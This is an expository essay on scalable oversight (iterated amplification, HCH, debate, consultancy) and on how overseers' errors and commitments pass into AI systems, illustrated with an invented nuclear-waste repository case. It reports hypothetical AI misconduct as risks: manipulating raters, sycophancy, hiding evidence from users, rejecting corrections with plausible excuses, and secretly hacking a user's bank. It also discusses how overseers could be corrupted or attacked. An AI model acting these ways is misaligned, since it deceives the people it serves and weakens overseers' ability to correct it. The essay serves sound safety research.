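# How far scalable oversight depends on the reliability and values of its human overseers

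## What the human overseer does in iterated amplification and debate

Scalable oversight is a problem in AI safety research. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines it as providing reliable supervision when a system's capabilities may exceed those of its evaluator, human or otherwise. Two of its main methods, iterated amplification and debate, came out of OpenAI in 2018. Both use some of the AI system's own ability to help a human overseer judge, but they still start from the overseer, whose answers, approvals or rankings (the oversight signal) train or correct the system.

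Researchers disagree about how good the overseer's judgement has to be. An overseer may know too little about the subject, share the biases most people have, or be attached to a belief that the right answer would undermine. How much these flaws matter depends on where human judgement enters the procedure and how it is used afterwards.

### Why human judgement becomes the bottleneck

Machine learning needs a training signal, some way of scoring what the system does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. For a game of Go, a program can supply it, because the rules settle who won. For labelling images or driving well, people can supply it by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network,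 are "beyond human scale", because one person can neither do them nor take in enough to judge how well a machine does them. The eventual results would show how well the machine did, but they can come too slowly to train a system. A new transit system, for example, takes about ten years to show whether it was a good idea.

Researchers usually get round this by using a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the real aim. Christiano and colleagues are wary of this because user satisfaction, for example, may track long-term benefit to society reasonably well only until a system optimises it hard. The system may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

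*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes a similar distinction, using an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Some answers are easy to find, and others are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a person who could not control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip can still recognise a good backflip. Other answers are hard even to check, because they may contain flaws too subtle for the person to notice. The paper's example is a Go move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program. Only someone who plays roughly as well as AlphaZero could judge how good the move is. If the judge cannot tell a better answer from a worse one, training on the judge's verdicts gives the system no incentive to produce the better one.

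### One round of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification relies on the fact that a person with helpers can usually do more than the same person alone. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human and X for the AI system, and Amplify(H, X) for H working with several copies of X. A round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q.
2. H writes a subquestion that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
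3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
4. After many such questions, developers train X to predict A directly from Q, without the intermediate steps. This is distillation, in which a faster system learns to imitate the overseer and helpers together.
5. The improved X replaces the old copies as H's helper, and the round starts again.

At first the model X answers at random, so the human H ignores it and answers the easy questions alone. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones for copies of X to answer, X learns from the results, and the process repeats with harder questions. Even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the combined system is still a better teacher than X alone.

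Ajeya Cotra's outline of the method, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares it with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaGo Zero, a slow search through possible moves improves on a neural network's first guess, and the network then trains to predict the result of the search. The search is a fixed algorithm, whereas a person directs the corresponding step in iterated amplification. Cotra's example is a personal assistant. The human assigns one copy of it to find a meeting time, another to order lunch and another to balance the client's budget, then combines the results.

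The human chooses the subquestions and decides what to conclude from the subanswers. These decisions define the task, since there is no outside measure of a good answer. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a comparison of two transit designs, the top question splits into usefulness, cost and risk, and cost splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to weigh present costs against future ones. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgements along with the skill, but it would learn bad judgements in the same way.

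The method also needs relatively few decisions from the overseer. Human time is expensive, so the developers train a second model to predict H's choices, and this model stands in for H when they generate training data for X. In the 2018 experiments, on five puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, the method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. However, H was played by a hand-written algorithm, not a person, and it split every puzzle correctly. Christiano and colleagues say that the results don't show whether people can decompose real tasks. The experiments also didn't test an overseer who makes mistakes.

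Designers also choose how much the overseer sees. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes between high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task, can read whatever that time allows, and mainly needs to be trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only very small inputs. Christiano roughly guesses that inputs with about as much variety as ten words of ordinary English would probably be safe, and that inputs the size of thirty-eight words probably would not. The restriction guards against an input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, that corrupts one copy of the overseer and then spreads to others. But people use a good deal of tacit knowledge when they see a whole problem, and much of that knowledge is lost when the problem is cut into ten-word pieces.

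If the rounds continued forever with unlimited data and an unlimited model, X would converge on what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as a massive tree of humans consulting one another. A person receives a question and may put subquestions to copies of themselves, who may consult further copies, and so on. If each asks ten subquestions, the tree holds 1,111 copies by the third level below the top. Nobody can build HCH, but it describes what the trained system approximates, so it can be used to ask whether that target is any good.

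Hubinger answers that this probably depends heavily on "the specific humans used" and on the policy they follow. He adds that the humans in the tree need not be typical, since only the people who supply the training data have to be able to break hard tasks down. Cotra's outline similarly requires that at least some human experts be capable enough to eventually solve anything, given time and assistants. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorses as a reasonable account of his views, he also counts on the system being corrigible, meaning disposed to help its overseers stay informed and in control, to guard against distortion on the way down the tree.

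### Debate, consultancy and training on human preferences

In debate, two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues suggest instructions such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that the two sides find most worth contesting, which should end in a claim simple enough to judge. The method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter. They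 tested it on images of handwritten digits, using as the judge an image classifier that saw only a few pixels and had no stake in the answer. Shown six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

In amplification, the overseer has to think of the subquestion that would expose a mistake, whereas a debate judge only has to recognize that an objection is sound once an opponent with a strong incentive to find the mistake has raised it. Judging still takes some expertise, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) points out. It also takes more time than people have, so developers would train a model of the judge to decide most debates.

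Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a comparison condition for debate. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong, and the judge hears no opposing side. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found that both human and AI judges make more mistakes with a consultant than with two debaters if the consultant has to defend a wrong answer in half of the cases. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Results depend on the set-up, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a version in which the consultant is not forced to argue for a falsehood, which makes consultancy harder for debate to beat. Someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the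 same position as a consultancy judge.

Training on human preferences is simpler than amplification or debate. A rater compares the system's outputs and says which is better, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This suits matters of taste and tasks that people can judge but not perform. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of film recommendations. No fact settles which film is good, but a system can learn to maximise the viewer's approval. The rater has no helpers to split up the question and no opponent to point out flaws. If raters prefer to hear what they already believe, the system will tend to tell them that, which is called sycophancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns more generally that advanced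 systems under human supervision may learn to exploit the biases people rely on.

### Three ways an overseer can fail

The simplest failing is a lack of competence, where the overseer does not know something or cannot follow the argument. For example, someone who thinks that plutonium with a half-life of 24,000 years is all gone after that time will misjudge many questions about nuclear waste, but a short lesson would correct the mistake.

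Ordinary bias affects even people who know the subject and have no stake in it. Irving and colleagues worry most about belief bias, a judge's tendency to accept or reject an argument based on what the judge already believed about the question, regardless of the argument's logic. The remedies they list include more practice, better instructions and giving more weight to judges who show less of the bias.

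A value commitment is a belief or value that a person holds as part of a religion, a faction or a self-image and is reluctant to give up. The person may understand the evidence perfectly well. Irving and colleagues cite work by the legal scholar Dan Kahan in which people can score higher on science tests when they are told to answer with what is known rather than what they believe. Some of the wrong answers therefore seem to come from people who know the accepted one. Unlike someone correcting an ordinary mistake, a person who gives up a commitment loses something unrelated to the question itself, such as their standing in a congregation or party, or their view of themselves. A lesson or a clearer instruction does not obviously reduce that loss, though how stubborn such commitments are in practice is an empirical matter.

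The effect of an overseer's mistakes on training depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors vary from one judgement to the next and average out, but systematic errors recur in the same direction on the same kind of question, so averaging does not remove them. Irving and colleagues remark that a system trained to imitate its data cannot go beyond that data "except by removing unsystematic errors". Suppose an overseer answers a thousand questions about corroding metal and gets a hundred wrong. If the errors are random, a system trained on her answers finds no pattern in them and may learn the rule behind the other nine hundred. If all hundred concern salt water and are too optimistic, the system learns that salt water is harmless. *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, recommends majority votes among several copies of a system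 to protect against occasional failures, but voting does not correct a mistake that all the copies share.

Incompetence produces random errors through guesses and systematic errors through misconceptions. Biases and commitments mostly produce systematic ones. HCH in its basic form is a tree of copies of one person, all with the same commitments, whereas people in a varied group may have commitments that bias them in different directions. Random errors can also do harm if enough of them accumulate on the way to the top of a large tree.

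### An invented case: the waste repository

Suppose a government asks an amplified system whether a certain rock formation can hold nuclear waste for 100,000 years. Nobody can wait to find out, and no single specialist covers the whole question. An overseer might split it up as follows:

- Will the rock stay intact?
  - How often has the nearby fault moved?
  - Will an ice sheet cover the site, and what would it do to the rock?
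- How long will the metal canisters last before they leak?
- Once they leak, how long will the waste take to reach the surface?
- How much exposure is acceptable for the people living there then?

Suppose also that the true answer is no, by a small margin. The canisters last 75,000 years and the waste takes another 20,000 years to reach the surface, for a total of 95,000 years.

Three people might oversee this system. The first belongs to a religion that dates the Earth at a few thousand years, the second belongs to a party that campaigned for the site, and the third is an engineer who signed an earlier safety report on the site and sees herself as careful. These examples illustrate how an error can enter and spread, and are not claims about religious believers, party members or engineers in general.

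The religious overseer misjudges the fault. The rock shows ten movements, which dating methods spread over ten million years, so the chance of another during the life of the repository is roughly one in ten. If the Earth is 6,000 years old, the same ten movements average one every 600 years, which implies more than 160 during the life of the repository, so the overseer rejects the site. The verdict happens to be correct here, which makes the mistake harder to spot, but the same reasoning would reject sound sites. The overseer underestimates the risk from the ice sheet, because the long record of past ice ages doesn't fit into a short history of the Earth and so gives them no reason to expect another. They may be as reliable as anyone in judging the canisters.

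The party member misjudges the movement of water. Three boreholes give travel times to the surface of 400,000, 250,000 and 20,000 years. He blames the lowest reading on a faulty instrument and reports "at least 250,000". If a rival site had produced that reading, he would have asked for more drilling. Adding 75,000 years for the canisters brings the total to 325,000, and the site passes. He may also set the acceptable exposure higher than other people would, but that is a value judgement and less clearly an error.

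The signatory knows more about canisters than either of the others. Her report put their lifetime at 150,000 years. New measurements show the metal corroding twice as fast, which halves the figure to 75,000. She finds reasons to doubt the new laboratory's methods, good enough that an outsider could not easily tell whether she is protecting her report or the standard of evidence. She answers 150,000, and adding the correct 20,000 gives 170,000, so the site passes again.

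In each case one bad subanswer is enough to make the final answer wrong, even if the person combining the subanswers makes no mistake. That person sees only a figure, such as one fault movement every 600 years, and not the belief that produced it. Distillation makes the figure harder to trace, because the new system learns to give such answers directly. In the next round it gives them to anyone who asks about an old fault, whether the question concerns waste, a dam or a gas field. The party member's error may spread less predictably. Depending on which other questions he answered, the system could learn to discard bad news about this site, bad news about any site, or low readings in general.

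If the same three people judged a debate, they would at least hear the objection, because an opponent would bring up the third borehole or the new corrosion measurements. But Irving and colleagues note that a debate follows a single path through the possible arguments, and that this path may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. An honest debater who relied on the dating of the rock would have this problem with the religious overseer, and would have to win the point about the fault some other way.

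## The view that an ordinary, well-meaning overseer is enough

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, could accept everything in the repository case and still think that ordinary people can train a safe system. On his view, the overseer has to teach the system to try to help people and to leave them able to notice and correct its mistakes, but the overseer doesn't have to be right about rocks or corrosion. Whether this demands less of the overseer depends on what he means by alignment.

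### What Christiano means by alignment

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), an AI system is aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns only the system's motives. Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who is doing their best for H but may misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or not realise that H would mind it. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. Christiano still calls an assistant aligned if they buy apples because they think H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. An aligned assistant also tries to find out what H prefers, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying it would be to ask, and may get that wrong too.

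Christiano's definition of alignment does not require a correct understanding of values, wise use of the system or good outcomes. He allows that an aligned system could kill everyone by mistake. A system that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned, because its secrecy shows that it knows people don't want this. But if a system runs simulations that contain suffering minds without realizing that this is wrong, he calls that a moral error by a system that may well be aligned.

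He draws the line here because he thinks the problems he leaves out are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. If "aligned" meant "leads to good outcomes", alignment research would have to include the physics needed to avoid an accident in a high-energy experiment. He was still using the narrow definition in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, where his stock example of misalignment was a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

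The view that an ordinary overseer is enough depends heavily on this definition. Under it, success means a system that is trying to do what the government wants, so an overseer's belief that the Earth is 6,000 years old is an ordinary mistake, which the system or the government might still discover. If success meant a correct decision about the repository, that overseer would fail immediately. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, and that "what H wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". This is a problem when people have value commitments, because they may want a safe repository and also want a particular answer about whether it is safe.

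### Why a rough start might be good enough

Someone is more likely to discover the wrong date if the system helps people look for its mistakes. In *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly to include this kind of help, as well as helping people work out whether they built the right thing and fix it if they didn't. His intuition is that a corrigible system is also aligned, but that an aligned system need not be corrigible. For example, a system that pursued someone's long-term values very effectively might take control away from them for a while to expand faster or keep them safer.

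He argues that corrigibility corrects itself because of the kind of successors a corrigible system would prefer. Most systems would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so one that has learned a distorted version of the overseer's preferences will pass the distortion on. A corrigible system would prefer successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would like the rough version improved, so it helps to improve it.

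Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that many different starting points lead towards an acceptable result. He compares a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than on a balance beam. He applies the same idea to amplification, where the combined system's values may drift, but the system will keep trying to correct the drift as long as it stays corrigible.

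The argument needs at least five things to be true:

1. The system starts out close enough to corrigible. It has to predict, for example, that people want the off button to work and don't want anyone to lie to them. Christiano thinks this is fairly easy, because it is simpler to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to come up with a misleading plan. The overseer has to object to deception, and to do so consistently enough for the system to learn the pattern.
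2. The overseer wants the system's faults repaired. The system helps with repairs because it expects the overseer to welcome them, so the overseer must be willing to see errors fixed, including convenient ones.
3. Someone can find the faults and fix them. With the system's help, the overseer may not need to discover a fault alone, but does need to understand a report of one and act on it.
4. Nothing likely to happen will knock the system out of the basin. Christiano grants that some small changes to a mind would do this, and he relies on the design of the system to make them unlikely. This is mostly a demand on the designers, although an overseer whom someone could talk into sabotage would also be a danger.
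5. The system stays corrigible in unfamiliar situations. This is a demand on machine learning and asks nothing of the overseer. Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility is no protection against failures of this kind. The most plausible remedy, he thinks, is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system misbehave and train it on them.

These all require an overseer who dislikes deception and is willing to be corrected, which is more specific than meaning well. The overseer doesn't need to know any geology or have especially admirable values.

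Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Christiano credits with introducing corrigibility to AI research, doubts that learned corrigibility would last. A system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent and do something extreme. Yudkowsky therefore wouldn't rely on corrigibility unless people could formalise it and check it themselves. Christiano replies that corrigibility would be built into the way the system reasons, rather than held as a principle it might reconsider. He thinks there is maybe a 50–50 chance that a clean concept of corrigibility exists that people could state in advance.

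A more recent criticism is about whether anyone can find the faults. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can only test on a lake. The builder can fix every leak that appears there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. A builder who understands waves and materials can allow for the difference. Gillen thinks AI developers can't, because they don't know how the effects of training carry over to new conditions, and training away a visible fault may just teach the system to pass the test. The system can't help much either, since it is also guessing how it will change. He agrees that each repair improves the odds a little, but he expects developers to run out of visible faults quickly and thinks the approach will almost certainly fail.

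Gillen reached that estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every test, and he acknowledges that this could make him too pessimistic. If he is right, a wiser overseer would not help much, because nobody could see the dangerous flaws. His criticism therefore weakens the self-correction argument but does not support selecting overseers more carefully.

There is little experimental evidence to settle this. Max Harms makes a related proposal, that corrigibility should be a system's only goal. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, essentially no empirical work has followed, including benchmarks or training runs. Harms also disagrees with Christiano's expectation that corrigibility will emerge from training a system to satisfy people's short-term preferences.

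### The people who train the system and the people it serves

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, had warned AI designers against assuming that humans are safe. Christiano replied in an online exchange that humans have two separate roles in iterated amplification. Overseers supply examples of corrigible reasoning, because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to program it. Users are the people the finished system helps to get what they "really" want. Christiano usually pictures the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains the system to answer questions such as what it should do to be corrigible to Alice, the customer it is working for.

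He requires a good deal of reliability from the people who train the system, but doesn't give an acceptable error rate. He considers solving their safety problems "necessary to solve intent alignment". Part of the solution is to train them to fail less often and to reach the competence that amplification needs to start. The rest is to use them in ways that are robust to their remaining problems, since it seems clear to him that no training will remove most of these.

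The overseer can be an ordinary person, but probably needs some training. A well-meaning beginner might split the question "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" The resulting system would act on its own approximate picture of the user's values, and nothing in the procedure would make it check with the user. Overseers would have to learn not to split the question that way, which takes some knowledge of AI safety as well as good intentions.

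The motives of these people matter too. Christiano says that a system corrigible to the engineer will be corrigible to the customer only if the engineer is appropriately motivated. He expects real engineers to have imperfect motives, so he expects the system to be imperfectly corrigible. He thinks this is much like people's relationship with the makers of other technologies.

He sets no standard of reliability for the user. Users are whoever wants help, and he sees little sense in replacing them with highly trained supervisors. He doesn't assume users' values will stay sound, and he suggests AI systems that are better at helping people clarify what they want, safer default settings on manipulative technologies, more influence for wise people, and research into how people can deliberate well. But his definition of alignment doesn't cover these measures or the question of what users would want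 after more reflection.

Dai noted that *Corrigibility* described only one human, who trains the system, receives its help and supplies the preferences it should learn. The argument for self-correction is simplest in that case, because the person who can correct the system is also the one it is supposed to satisfy. If an engineer trains the system and a customer uses it, the customer may see faults that the engineer never hears about. Christiano answered that he was mostly describing how the finished system behaves towards the person it works for. He added that he had become less convinced that corrigibility was the right way to think about what happens inside amplification.

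### Why small questions ask less of a person

Using people robustly mostly means being careful about what they see. Christiano and colleagues saw splitting up a question as a way to get answers that no single person could give. Christiano thinks it can also make the people who answer more secure.

In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways he might fail. In the first, on one random day in a million, he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Working with several copies of himself would deal with this. If ten copies lapsed independently, two would lapse on the same day only about once in 22 billion days, and the rest could outvote them. In the second, which he calls an attack, something makes him fail every time he encounters it. Copies would not help here, because an argument clever enough to persuade one of them to sabotage the project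 would persuade all ten.

He proposes small questions as a defence against attacks, which is the reason for having low-bandwidth overseers. In a version called meta-execution, each person handles a small part of the input or of the reasoning and decides what to do with it, and nobody sees the whole.

It is also easier to check how people handle small inputs. The ten-word limit allows roughly a hundred million inputs, which a thousand people could check in under two weeks of non-stop work at ten seconds per input. A thirty-eight-word limit allows about 10^30, and people could check only a tiny fraction of them.

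Small questions also take less knowledge to answer. Christiano describes a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, and defends this by saying that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at about 60 degrees. The debater then makes still simpler claims until the two sides disagree about a single pixel, which the judge checks. After three rounds, Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily. The trial was informal, and it used a question that can be reduced to claims about pixels.

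Making the questions smaller doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to work out how to divide the problem and recombine the pieces without the tacit knowledge lost in dividing it. Small questions have so few possible inputs that developers could record the person's answer to each one and use the list in place of the person. Any skill would then have to come from how the procedure combines the answers, so its designers need much more than ordinary good sense. Christiano hopes to start with a modest system that gets better at understanding users as developers amplify it, without turning against them.

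### The three overseers again

Small questions would help most with the party member in the repository case. If he saw the three borehole readings without knowing which site they came from, he would have no reason to favour the convenient ones and would probably ask for more drilling. The context is harder to hide from the engineer who signed the earlier report. She could judge the new laboratory's methods without seeing the corrosion figure, but she knows the field and might well recognise the experiment.

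A ten-word question is long enough to involve the religious overseer's belief, as "How old is this rock?" does. The designers could split the question further and ask only how long a sample with a given half-life would take to lose half its radioactive material, which the overseer could calculate. But someone would eventually have to ask whether the rate of decay has always been the same, and the overseer's doctrine may determine that answer too. Every copy of this overseer would give the same answer. Keeping questions small does little to correct what overseers already believe, though it protects them from being persuaded of something new.

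Teaching the system a wrong date is not sabotage by itself, and whether a fixed doctrine damages the training role in Christiano's sense depends on what else the overseer teaches. Suppose the religious overseer writes that the rock is at most 6,000 years old, that geologists put it at more than ten million, and that the user should see both figures. The system learns a false date, but it also learns to tell people about evidence against its answer, and the government can overrule it. Suppose instead the overseer believes such evidence misleads people and leaves it out for their own good. The system then learns to keep users uninformed, which goes against corrigibility.

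By this standard the engineer could do more damage than the religious overseer, even though she knows the most about canisters. When the new measurements arrive, she shows the system how to find respectable reasons for rejecting a correction. If it learns to do this only with corrosion data, it will get the canisters' lifetime wrong. If it learns to do this whenever someone corrects it, it is no longer corrigible, and that may be hard to notice because its reasons will sound good.

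Doctrine is also a problem for the assumption that overseers want faults repaired. If the system started dating the rock correctly, the religious overseer would regard that as a fault, and a corrigible system would help change the date back to 6,000 years. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect the system to move closer to what the overseer wants. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Wei Dai, 2022) raises the further question of whether that would also bring it closer to the right values.

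If these people only used a system that others had trained well, their commitments would do a different kind of damage. The system would give the religious user an explanation of how geologists date the rock, the party member the data from the third borehole, and the engineer the new measurements. It wouldn't quietly substitute its own figures, because that would be deceptive. Any of these users could ignore the information and make a bad decision. The system would still be aligned by Christiano's definition, even if that decision harmed people living near the repository.

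The worst arrangement is for the same person to train the system and use it. If the party member trained the system and then asked it about his site, it might well discount the third borehole just as he does, and he would take its answer as confirmation. Someone else using the same system might at least ask why its answer gave only two readings for three boreholes.

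## The view that the overseer's own flaws pass into the system

The government in the repository case could turn away all three overseers and hire people with no doctrine, party or earlier report to protect. Wei Dai doubts that this would be enough. He thinks careful, well-meaning people also have "human safety problems", meaning faults of judgement and motivation like those researchers worry about in AI systems. He set out the idea in two short posts in December 2018. They are listed with his later writing on the subject on *Human-AI Safety*, an index page on the forum LessWrong. In his view, a system can learn its overseer's faults and also give the overseer new ones.

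### How a helpful system could corrupt its overseer

A machine-learned function is mostly reliable on inputs like those it was trained on. It may fail when conditions change (distributional shift) or when given an input chosen to make it fail (an adversarial example). Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different, since people's instincts also formed on a narrow range of cases.

Suppose someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it all right to shut the game down? Does it matter whether the player saves it first, never intends to resume it, or knows that identical creatures are living in another copy? Leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because if there is nothing wrong with stopping it, the player may be wasting resources that could do much more good elsewhere. Dai doesn't trust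 anyone's gut feeling on these questions.

A system that was honestly trying to help could put people in this position quite often. It could give them power faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer them something far more addictive than today's video games and social media. In trying to find out what they most want, it could in effect search for the options they are worst at judging. If they asked for a moral argument, it could produce one that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai accepts that some of this would happen without AI, but he expects AI to make it worse by speeding up new technologies more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle them.

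Even asking the overseer for guidance carries some risk. A corrigible system should ask when it is unsure, which would happen often in a fast-changing world. In the repository case, it might ask whether people 80,000 years from now matter less than people today, and include the best arguments on each side to help the overseer give a considered answer. If one of those arguments was persuasive but wrong, the overseer would change their mind, their answer would go into the training data, and the next version of the system would learn it.

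Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks the analogy with machine learning is weaker than it looks. He agrees that people's quick value judgements would be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, but people can also reason explicitly, and they should often be able to notice when they can't judge a situation well. Image classifiers fail on pictures that barely differ from their training data, whereas explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai replies that reasoning may eventually reach the right answer, given time and friendly people to talk to, but that it is often wrong in the meantime and may succeed only for the few people who are especially good at it.

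Another commenter trusted instinct more than reasoning, because someone's grand theory of society may call for killing a whole class of people while their gut tells them that this is wrong. Dai came to think that each is a safety check on the other. The check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or when one is so confident that it overrides the other. He suggests that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be cases where some people got past this check in others, and he doubts that it would hold against a much more capable persuader. These examples make it plausible that persuasion can defeat the check in very large numbers of people. They are weaker evidence about a system that is trying to help, because the persuaders mostly wanted to persuade.

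Shah replies that a dangerous question would also corrupt an overseer who thought of it unaided. The overseer and the system could work out a theory of how values become corrupted, and the system could hold back risky questions until they had one.

Christiano agrees that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He describes his disagreement with Dai as a mild, quantitative one about how important each problem is and how much extra work on it would help. By "badly" he means by an idealised standard that people endorse, roughly the judgement they would reach with more time, information and reflection. Dai's argument depends on some standard of this kind to answer one reader's question of how a person's values can be wrong if they are themselves the standard.

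Some philosophers doubt present human values for a different reason: natural selection shaped at least some of them in a way that undermines them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that anyone trying to align AI has to deal with these evolutionary debunking arguments. They add that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. If the debunking arguments are sound, some of the values that overseers pass on were unreliable before any AI system disturbed them.

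Dai also worries that systems working for somebody else could deliberately corrupt people. Training a system to manipulate someone is fairly simple, because it can check whether the target has adopted the new values. Training a system to defend someone is harder, because nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful information, and cutting the person off from all outside contact would stunt their moral development. An overseer's good intentions therefore give little protection against someone else's system. Shah sees manipulation mainly as a problem of incentives, which policy might address, and would rather work on keeping powerful systems out of such contests, while Dai would try both.

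### The dilemma over how much an overseer sees

Showing overseers only small questions, as Christiano proposes, would protect them from much of this, but Dai argues that it would also take away the knowledge they need to be helpful.

Dai compares being helpful to translating. A good translator knows far more about two languages than they could write down, and can use that knowledge only when they see a whole sentence in context. When Dai tries to observe himself being helpful, he finds that he builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about that person and about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. He then looks for a course of action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He can't fully explain how he does this, so he couldn't write it out as steps for people who each see only a few words.

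In the repository case, someone who sees only the question "Is 95,000 close to 100,000?" might answer yes, which is sensible in most contexts. But anyone who had seen the original request would know that the government had set a minimum and that the site falls short of it. Dai expects an overseer restricted in this way to be too literal without realising it, because people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence has more than one meaning.

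The overseer could look at whole problems instead, but would then be exposed to everything the small questions were meant to keep out. Dai concludes that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he doesn't see how it could be.

Christiano had anticipated part of this. He accepted that an overseer limited to about a billion common queries would lose some abilities, and suggested that the amplified system could recover them from outside sources such as books, recordings and questions to human experts. Dai had two objections:

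- If the restricted overseers contribute little except carrying out literal instructions, it isn't clear why amplification would be a better way to learn from those sources than ordinary machine learning.
- Learning from outside experts brings back the original choice. If the system shows them whole problems it may corrupt them, and if it shows them fragments it won't learn everything they know.

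In the discussion that followed, Christiano mainly answered that Dai was counting ordinary mistakes as failures of corrigibility. Dai had imagined asking an AI system to make him some money, and the system secretly hacking into his bank because it didn't know he would object. Christiano regards this as a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the system hid the hacking because it knew Dai would correct it, or if it cut back its usual ways of keeping people informed. He thinks failures of corrigibility are much easier to avoid, because a system has to do something active to cause them. The system would still need to start out competent enough to correct itself, and he agreed that Dai's argument bears mainly on whether it would. He expects a competent system to avoid something as obvious as hacking a bank, and doesn't think even that mistake would stop the system from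 correcting itself.

Dai added a note to his post acknowledging that he had misread what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. The exchange narrows the dilemma a lot, because an overseer who sees only fragments might still teach a system to be honest and open to correction.

It is less clear whether such a system would be useful. Dai argued that if it understood users less well than a typical person does, it would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano didn't expect it to be substantially more dangerous than a human assistant. He thought that by the time the system reached human level, its understanding of people would depend mostly on the model's size and how it used its capacity, not on the early stages of training.

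Alex Zhu, another participant, questioned whether a system could know when to check with anyone. It has to recognise which actions are serious, and he thought this requires seeing the world much as the person it works for does. He compared a system without that shared view to an experienced chief executive, hired by a company's founder, who has no feel for what made the company good and may wreck it without noticing. Christiano disagreed, because a system can miss the moral importance of a decision without resisting correction.

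Christiano also conceded that a giant organisation of aligned agents can itself be unaligned. He hoped to show that each round of amplification preserves alignment, but said the argument wasn't trivial. He wanted amplification experiments to show how complex tasks break down into simple ones and where the breakdown introduces unwanted aims. Designers would still have to study this even if good people answered only small questions.

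### Training a system to do philosophy

Christiano's answers depend on being able to treat moral and philosophical mistakes separately from alignment. In his argument from philosophical difficulty, Dai argues that those mistakes might never be corrected. He thinks a good long-term future depends on getting hard philosophical questions right, such as what people owe to the creatures in the game. If overseers can't tell good philosophical reasoning from bad, they can't train a system to reason well about philosophy, because it will learn whatever they approve of.

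In science and engineering, overseers can judge a system's work by test results as well as by their own opinion of it. If a system designs a canister and the canister corrodes, that is evidence against the design, however good the reasoning seemed. Dai says that philosophy has nothing comparable, not even simulations. Developers can therefore push machine learning much harder in technology without it going wrong. If they push as hard in philosophy, and the overseer can't tell sound arguments from merely convincing ones, training will reward arguments for being convincing, whether or not they are sound.

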